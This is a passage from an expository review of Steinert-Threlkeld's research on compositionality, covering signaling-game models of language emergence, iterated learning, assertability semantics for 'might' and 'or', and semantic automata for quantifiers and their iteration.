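Attention changed the structure of the code without making the players more successful. In the one- and two-property games they did slightly worse with it, so this experiment gives no evidence that composition made learning easier. The receiver's design also settled much of the outcome in advance, since only the first signal could direct its attention to a property and only the second could guide its choice of object. The networks had to learn which signal stood for which property and which extreme, but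 the two signals' separate roles were built in. Steinert-Threlkeld calls for designs that assume less about what the receiver attends to, and for players who send sequences of any length and are penalised for long messages and large vocabularies.

Some later work has followed these lines. Computational linguists have used the Extremity Game to study whether discrete signals and compositional ones emerge together. Todd and colleagues used neural agents as well as Roth–Erev learners in their game about identifying the negation sign. *Emergent Communication with Attention* reports that giving both the speaker and the listener attention led to more compositional languages in a game about identifying objects, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to the Extremity Game.

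### Is compositionality the right thing to explain?

LaCroix thinks that research on the origins of language should aim at something other than compositionality. A talk abstract, *Less is More* (2018), criticizes signaling models for targeting the compositionality of human language and overlooking the difference between the sender's role and the receiver's. It argues that we should clarify what it would mean for signals to be compositional before asking how they became so. *Understanding "Compositionality" in Research on Language Emergence* argues that small changes of definition have given the word a different meaning in that field from the one it had in philosophy of language.

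LaCroix proposes reflexivity, the ability to communicate about communication, as a better target, and finds an example in the model by Barrett and colleagues, which adds an executive sender and an executive receiver to a game about black or white cats and dogs. Sometimes the receiver needs to know only the colour, sometimes only the animal, and sometimes both. The executive sender decides which of the two basic senders will signal, and the executive receiver decides whether to interpret the message as about colour, animal or both. Players succeed only if they send no more signals than they need.

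This gives each signal a use on its own. When Barrett and colleagues assigned one basic sender to colour and the other to animals, average success over a million rounds was 97%. When the senders had to develop these roles themselves, it was 91%, and about 74% of runs produced nearly perfect signaling. LaCroix points out that the basic players are still playing Barrett's old game, with an urn for each pair of signals. The executives add choices that refer to parts of that game.

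That is a good reason to study reflexivity, but not a reason to stop trying to explain compositionality. If executives who can refer to parts of a game help the other players develop a compositional language, reflexivity might explain compositionality. Freeborn replies more directly to LaCroix's pessimism about combining signals. The minimalist receiver retains the meanings of a signal's parts without any executives, so changing what the receiver can learn may be enough.

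### Learning across generations

The linguist Simon Kirby and colleagues have a different explanation, called iterated learning. Each generation learns its language from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech. If every outfit has an unrelated name, a child who never hears the name for a red suit can't pass it on. But a child who has heard about red dresses and blue suits may be able to work out how to describe a red suit if the language has reusable parts. Languages with reusable parts therefore survive transmission better. Ease of learning alone would favour a language with one word for everything, so the explanation also needs a pressure to distinguish different meanings.

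Freeborn cites experimental evidence for this process in people. In a 2008 study by Kirby, Cornish and Smith, participants quickly arrived at signals with recombinable parts and used those parts to interpret new messages. Freeborn thinks the problem of lost words affects simulated learners, not human ones.

Steinert-Threlkeld does not discuss iterated learning when he compares his work with rival models. In both explanations, reusable parts are valuable because learners have too little experience to master every signal separately. But his explanation relies on natural selection to spread compositional language, whereas in iterated learning the language itself can change as people pass it on, without any genetic change. Kirby titled a 2000 paper "Syntax without natural selection". Iterated learning does assume that learners can generalise from parts they have heard before, which the standard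 receiver in a signaling game cannot do.

Most direct discussion of the 2016 study, *Compositional Signaling in a Complex World*, has come from philosophers who work on signaling games. LaCroix adopted some of its formal definitions, and both LaCroix and Freeborn treat it as a standard model. The mathematics database MaRDI lists only five works that cite it. That figure understates its wider use, since much of the discussion is in philosophy, but it is not evidence of a large following outside this specialised literature.

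## How do composed meanings serve assertion, and what do they cost to compute?

### Assertion

In a signaling game, a message's meaning is the information it gives the receiver. Steinert-Threlkeld's chapter on communication starts from an argument against a similar view of sentences, long assumed by semanticists, on which composing the meanings of the parts yields the information a speaker conveys by asserting the whole.

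Suppose a group is talking about Susanne. "Susanne is the strongest participant" and "She is the strongest participant" then convey the same information. But adding "Every participant thinks that" to the front of each can produce different meanings. With "Susanne", the longer sentence is about everyone's opinion of Susanne, while with "she", it can mean that each participant thinks that she herself is the strongest. If a sentence contributed to longer sentences exactly what it conveys on its own, this would be a counterexample to compositionality.

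The usual response distinguishes a sentence's semantic value (what it contributes to longer sentences) from its assertoric content (what a speaker communicates by asserting it). "She" contributes an open place, which the context can fill with Susanne or "every participant" can fill with each participant in turn. Semantic value and context together must still determine what the speaker communicates.

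This distinction allows a new kind of expressivism, which Steinert-Threlkeld calls pragmatic expressivism. Expressivists in ethics hold that "Cheating is wrong" expresses disapproval and does not state a fact. They have trouble with "If cheating is wrong, then hiring someone to cheat is wrong", because a person can say this without disapproving of cheating. Pragmatic expressivism gives all sentences the same kind of semantic value and explains the difference between expressive and factual sentences by what speakers do with them. Speakers who assert an expressive sentence express a property of their own state of mind and invite others to share it.

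The philosopher Seth Yalcin has developed this view for "might". Suppose Marco says that the keys might be on the table. If he were reporting that his own knowledge leaves this open, a friend who had checked the table could not reasonably answer "No", since the report would be true. If he were reporting that their combined knowledge leaves it open, he would have no grounds for saying so. According to Yalcin, Marco expresses a state of mind that leaves the possibility open, and the friend declines to share it.

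Steinert-Threlkeld argues that the property a speaker expresses must not be disjunctive. Suppose an assertion expressed the property of either believing p or believing not-p. The speaker might believe p, and the hearer might accept the assertion by coming to believe not-p. Both would have the property but disagree about p. If assertion serves to coordinate attitudes, it should express a single attitude or a conjunction of attitudes.

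The argument is not conclusive. "The keys are on the table or in the car" expresses one belief, so it satisfies the rule, but the speaker may believe the first half and the hearer may come to believe the second. What counts as disjunctive also depends on which attitudes we treat as basic. If "having made up one's mind about p" were a basic attitude, the rule would allow the property it now forbids.

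Yalcin's theory breaks the rule. It evaluates a sentence at a possible world and an information state, which is the set of possible worlds that a body of information leaves open. "Might p" is true if p is true in at least one world in that set. "Or" has its ordinary meaning. A speaker who asserts a sentence expresses that it is true at every world their beliefs leave open.

Someone who said "Bernie Sanders might or might not win the Democratic nomination" in March 2016 would sound unsure, and a listener could object either that Sanders had no chance or that he would definitely win. But in Yalcin's theory the truth of "Sanders might win" depends only on the information state, so a state accepts the whole sentence if it accepts either half. Someone certain that Sanders will win accepts it, because their beliefs leave victory open. The sentence expresses the disjunctive property of leaving victory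 open or leaving defeat open, which everyone with consistent beliefs has.

Yu (2014), in *Epistemic modals under disjunction*, had already raised a related problem. Someone wondering how a die has landed can assert "It's at least four or it's probably odd" even if they can't assert either half, but Yalcin's theory predicts that they could always assert at least one of the halves.

Steinert-Threlkeld's alternative, assertability semantics, evaluates sentences at information states alone:

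- A state s supports a simple sentence p if p is true in every world in s.
- It supports "might φ" if some world in s, taken by itself, supports φ.
- It supports "φ and ψ" if it supports both.
- It supports "φ or ψ" if s = s₁ ∪ s₂, where s₁ supports φ and s₂ supports ψ.

The two parts in the last clause may overlap, and either may be empty. If a state s supports "might p or might q", one part contains a p-world and the other a q-world. Both worlds belong to s, so s supports "might p and might q". Conversely, if s contains a p-world and a q-world, both parts can be the whole of s. "Sanders might or might not win" therefore expresses uncertainty, as it should. For sentences without "might", the new clause for "or" gives the same results as classical logic.

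A theorem extends this to every sentence built from "not", "and", "or", "might" and "believes". Each is assertable in the same states as some sentence of the form

β and might α₁ and … and might αₙ,

where β and the αs do not contain "might". So every assertion expresses a belief together with a list of possibilities left open, which is never a disjunctive property.

The published proof has a gap in its treatment of negation. It replaces the sentence under "not" with another that is assertable in the same states, but the two may be deniable in different states. In this theory, "It must be raining" and "It is raining" are assertable in the same states, yet denying the first requires only a possibility of no rain. The theorem still holds if we prove the same form for assertability and deniability together. In *Informational dynamics of epistemic possibility modals* (2018), Hawke and Steinert-Threlkeld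 prove a similar result and add a rule for how a hearer comes to accept an assertion.

A defender of Yalcin could appeal to Paul Grice's account of how hearers infer more than a sentence literally means. If someone says that the keys are on the table or in the car, we infer that they don't know which, because otherwise they would have said so. Perhaps we infer uncertainty about Sanders in the same way. Steinert-Threlkeld replies that this reasoning doesn't support the inference on Yalcin's meanings, because the speaker had something better to say whatever their state of mind. A speaker certain of victory should say "He'll win", one certain of defeat should say "He won't", and an unsure one should say "He might win and he might not", which is stronger than the version with "or" and just as short. This defeats the simple Gricean explanation, though he allows that a more sophisticated one might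 work.

His theory also predicts that "It might be ice cream or it might be pie" implies that pie is possible, but "It might be that it's ice cream or pie" does not. He tested this on 118 participants recruited online. Each read one of three stories, with a sentence in one of these two forms. In one story, Charlie asks what his mother is having for dessert, and his sister Lorna answers with the sentence. Charlie replies, "That's true, but it can't be pie." Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the reply made sense. Participants found the reply significantly less acceptable when "or" joined two "might" clauses, and the choice of story made no significant difference. The result fits the theory, but Lorna's longer answer also mentions the possibility of pie in a clause of its own, which may make Charlie's contradiction more obvious.

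In *Semantic expressivism for epistemic modals*, which presents a later version of the theory, Hawke and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020) reject pragmatic expressivism and make the state of mind that a sentence expresses part of its semantic value. Their case rests mainly on how people use "might" and "must" with "or". They keep the splitting clause but revise "might", so that a state supports "might φ" unless it rejects φ. They also reply to a reviewer who thought speakers could cancel the inference from "or" to "and". In the reviewer's example, one player in a guessing game says "It might be red or it might be blue", and the other answers, "Yes, that's true, but only because it might be red." Hawke and Steinert-Threlkeld find this answer unusual, and find it much worse to agree and then add "even though it can't be blue".

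A drawback of the theory is that "Jones might be late for work" no longer implies "Jones might be late for work or he might be a murderer". Hawke and Steinert-Threlkeld accept this, because otherwise we could infer that Jones might be a murderer.

Reports of belief pose a harder problem. In the dissertation's system, "Jane believes it might be raining in Topeka" means the same as "Jane does not believe that it isn't raining in Topeka". If Jane has never heard of Topeka, the second sentence is true and the first seems false. Hawke's *Modal Knowledge for Expressivists* (2024), the main published follow-up, responds to problems with such reports by making knowledge and belief sensitive to topic and dividing them into fragments.

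Steinert-Threlkeld proves in *Uniform Definability in Assertability Semantics* that every sentence in the system has an equivalent without "or", but that no single recipe built from the other connectives can replace "or" everywhere. The contribution "or" makes to the meaning of sentences therefore has no general definition in terms of the other connectives.

### Computation

From the procedural perspective, a speaker must also be able to work out whether a composed sentence is true. Steinert-Threlkeld studies this with semantic automata, which Johan van Benthem introduced in 1986. To check "Every student attends classes", we go through the students in any order and write a string with 1 for each who attends and 0 for each who doesn't. The sentence is true if the string contains no 0. People who aren't students don't affect the result.

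A machine with two states can check this. It starts in an accepting state, stays there as long as it reads 1s, and moves permanently to a rejecting state at the first 0. "At least three" takes four states, one each for counts of zero, one, two, and three or more. "An even number of" takes two, since the machine only has to switch states at each 1.

"Most" requires more 1s than 0s, and no machine with a fixed number of states can check that for strings of every length. Since there are more possible runs of 1s than states, two runs of different lengths, i and j, with i less than j, must leave the machine in the same state. If i 0s follow each run, the machine must accept both strings or reject both, even though only the longer one has more 1s than 0s. A pushdown automaton can do this check using a stack, a memory in which it can add or remove symbols only at the top. It cancels each 1 against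 a 0, keeps any surplus on the stack, and accepts if the surplus consists of 1s.

In 2005 McMillan and colleagues tested whether this division corresponds to anything in the brain. They scanned 12 native English speakers judging 120 sentences about the colours of objects in pictures, 20 for each of six quantifiers: "all", "some", "at least 3", "less than half", "an odd number of" and "an even number of". Participants saw the sentence alone for ten seconds, then with a picture for two and a half, and then had seven and a half seconds to answer. Frontal regions associated with working memory became active only for the last three quantifiers, which first-order logic cannot define.

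Jakub Szymanik pointed out in 2007 that first-order definability was the wrong dividing line for testing the automata, because a machine without a stack can check "an even number of", which first-order logic cannot define. He and Marcin Zajenkowski later found that people responded fastest to "all" and "some", then to "an even number of", then to numerals like "at least 8", and most slowly to "most". In another study, they found that quantifiers like "most" burdened working memory more than "an even number of" did. These results fit the automata better, but they suggest that the number of states matters as well as the presence of a stack.

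The automata describe only part of how people check sentences. Someone considering "All U.S. presidents have served at least one year in office" might begin with Washington and Lincoln, or might remember at once that William Harrison served less than a year. The automaton specifies what would make the sentence true or false, but not which presidents to check first. In experiments by other researchers, who showed scenes for a fifth of a second or less, people judging "most" did not seem to pair objects off. Steinert-Threlkeld conjectures that with more time they would, at least approximately.

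How a scene is presented also matters. If it already pairs students who attend with students who don't, a checker only has to look at who is left over, and checking "most" no longer requires a stack. In 2015, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues reported initial experimental support for the idea that memory demands depend on how people encode the scene.

### Combining two quantifiers

All these sentences have one quantifier. "Every student takes at least three classes" has two, and the operation that combines them is called iteration. Write A for the students, B for the classes, R for the relation of taking, and Rₓ for everything student x takes. For a subject quantifier Q₁ and an object quantifier Q₂, the sentence is true if and only if

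Q₁(A, {x : Q₂(B, Rₓ)}).

In words, find the students who take at least three classes, then check whether they include every student.

In 2013 Steinert-Threlkeld and Thomas Icard extended the automata to such sentences. Each student now gets a block of 1s and 0s, one for each class, followed by a separator. With three students and four classes, the string might be

1111/1011/1101/

Each block contains at least three 1s, so the blocks yield 1, 1 and 1, and the automaton for "every" accepts. If the second student drops a class, that student's block might become 1001. The blocks then yield 1, 0 and 1, and the automaton rejects.

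A single machine for the whole task has a copy of the object quantifier's machine inside each state of the subject quantifier's machine. The inner copy reads a block. At the separator, the outer machine moves as if it had read a 1 when the inner copy accepts the block, and a 0 when it doesn't. A fresh inner copy then starts on the next block. The inner machine may need one extra starting state, so that the combined machine is in different states when it has just finished a block and when it is in the middle of one.

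If the outer machine has m states and the inner one n, the combined machine has at most m(n + 1). For "some" and "every", which have two states each, this gives 2 × 3 = 6. Fewer states are always enough when the outer machine needs at least two, although Steinert-Threlkeld states that m(n + 1) are sometimes necessary. Wherever the outer machine is in a rejecting state, the extra starting state behaves exactly like the original one, so we can merge the two. For "some" and "every", further merging reduces the six states to four in either order.

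Composition can thus make a machine larger. Steinert-Threlkeld's main result is that, for three classes of languages, it does not require a more powerful kind of machine. A language here is the set of strings a machine accepts:

- Star-free languages are those that first-order logic can define, such as the languages of "every" and "at least three".
- Regular languages are those that finite-state machines can check, and also include the language of "an even number of".
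- Deterministic context-free languages are those that pushdown automata can check without ever having a choice of moves, and also include the language of "most".

If the languages of two quantifiers both belong to the same one of these classes, so does the language of their iteration. This is least obvious for the third class, because both quantifiers may need a stack and the combined machine has only one. The combined machine puts a marker on top of whatever the outer machine has stored, runs the inner machine above it, and clears everything above the marker at the end of each block. McWhirter proved this result independently in 2014.

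The theorems cover only iteration, which is one way of combining meanings. "Different students answered different questions", in the sense that no two students answered exactly the same ones, is not an iteration. Suppose two students answered one question each. The sentence is true if the questions were different and false if they were the same. An iteration would have the same truth value in both cases, because its object quantifier depends only on how many questions each student answered.

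Van Benthem used the name "Frege boundary" for the line between sentences that are iterations and those that aren't. Edward Keenan had characterised it, but nobody knew whether an algorithm could always determine which side a sentence falls on. Steinert-Threlkeld proved that one can if the sentence's language is regular or deterministic context-free. Makoto Kanazawa suggested the proof he used for the regular case.

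The algorithm first checks whether acceptance depends only on the number of blocks, a case that is easy to handle separately. Otherwise it looks for two strings that differ in a single block, one accepted and the other rejected. In an iteration, the object quantifier must accept one of these two blocks and reject the other. For "Every student takes some class", the strings could be "1/" and "0/". The algorithm uses the two blocks as stand-ins for "yes" and "no", and recovers "every" by finding that "1/1/" is accepted and "1/0/" is rejected. It recovers "some" by trying other blocks in place of the first. It then recombines the two candidates and checks whether they give back the original language.

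That last check is impossible in general for context-free languages, the wider class that pushdown automata can recognise when they may have several possible moves at a step. Steinert-Threlkeld therefore conjectured that no algorithm can tell which context-free languages are iterations. A short argument shows he was right. Take any context-free language K of 0s and 1s that contains the strings "0" and "1". Let L contain every two-block string u/v/ in which u belongs to K or v begins with 1.

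If K contains all strings of 0s and 1s, L contains all two-block strings and is an iteration. If K leaves any out, membership in L depends on whether the first block is in K and whether the second begins with 1. An iteration must apply the same test to both blocks, except that the "yes" and "no" answers may be swapped. K contains both "0" and "1", so membership in K is neither the same test as beginning with 1 nor its opposite, and L is not an iteration. An algorithm that recognised iterations could therefore be used to decide whether K contains every string, which no algorithm can do for all context-free languages. But L treats the first block differently from the second, whereas ordinary quantifiers ignore order, so the argument leaves open whether the problem is undecidable for languages that come from such quantifiers.

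Szymanik, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues also began testing how people process iterated quantifiers. A preliminary study in 2013 found that people used more working memory and cognitive control for sentences with "some … every" than for sentences with "every … some". The automata do not yet explain this difference, because neither combination needs a stack and their machines have the same number of states. Steinert-Threlkeld concludes that the theory needs stronger principles connecting the machines to what people do when they check a sentence, and a single measure of complexity that covers machines with and without a stack.
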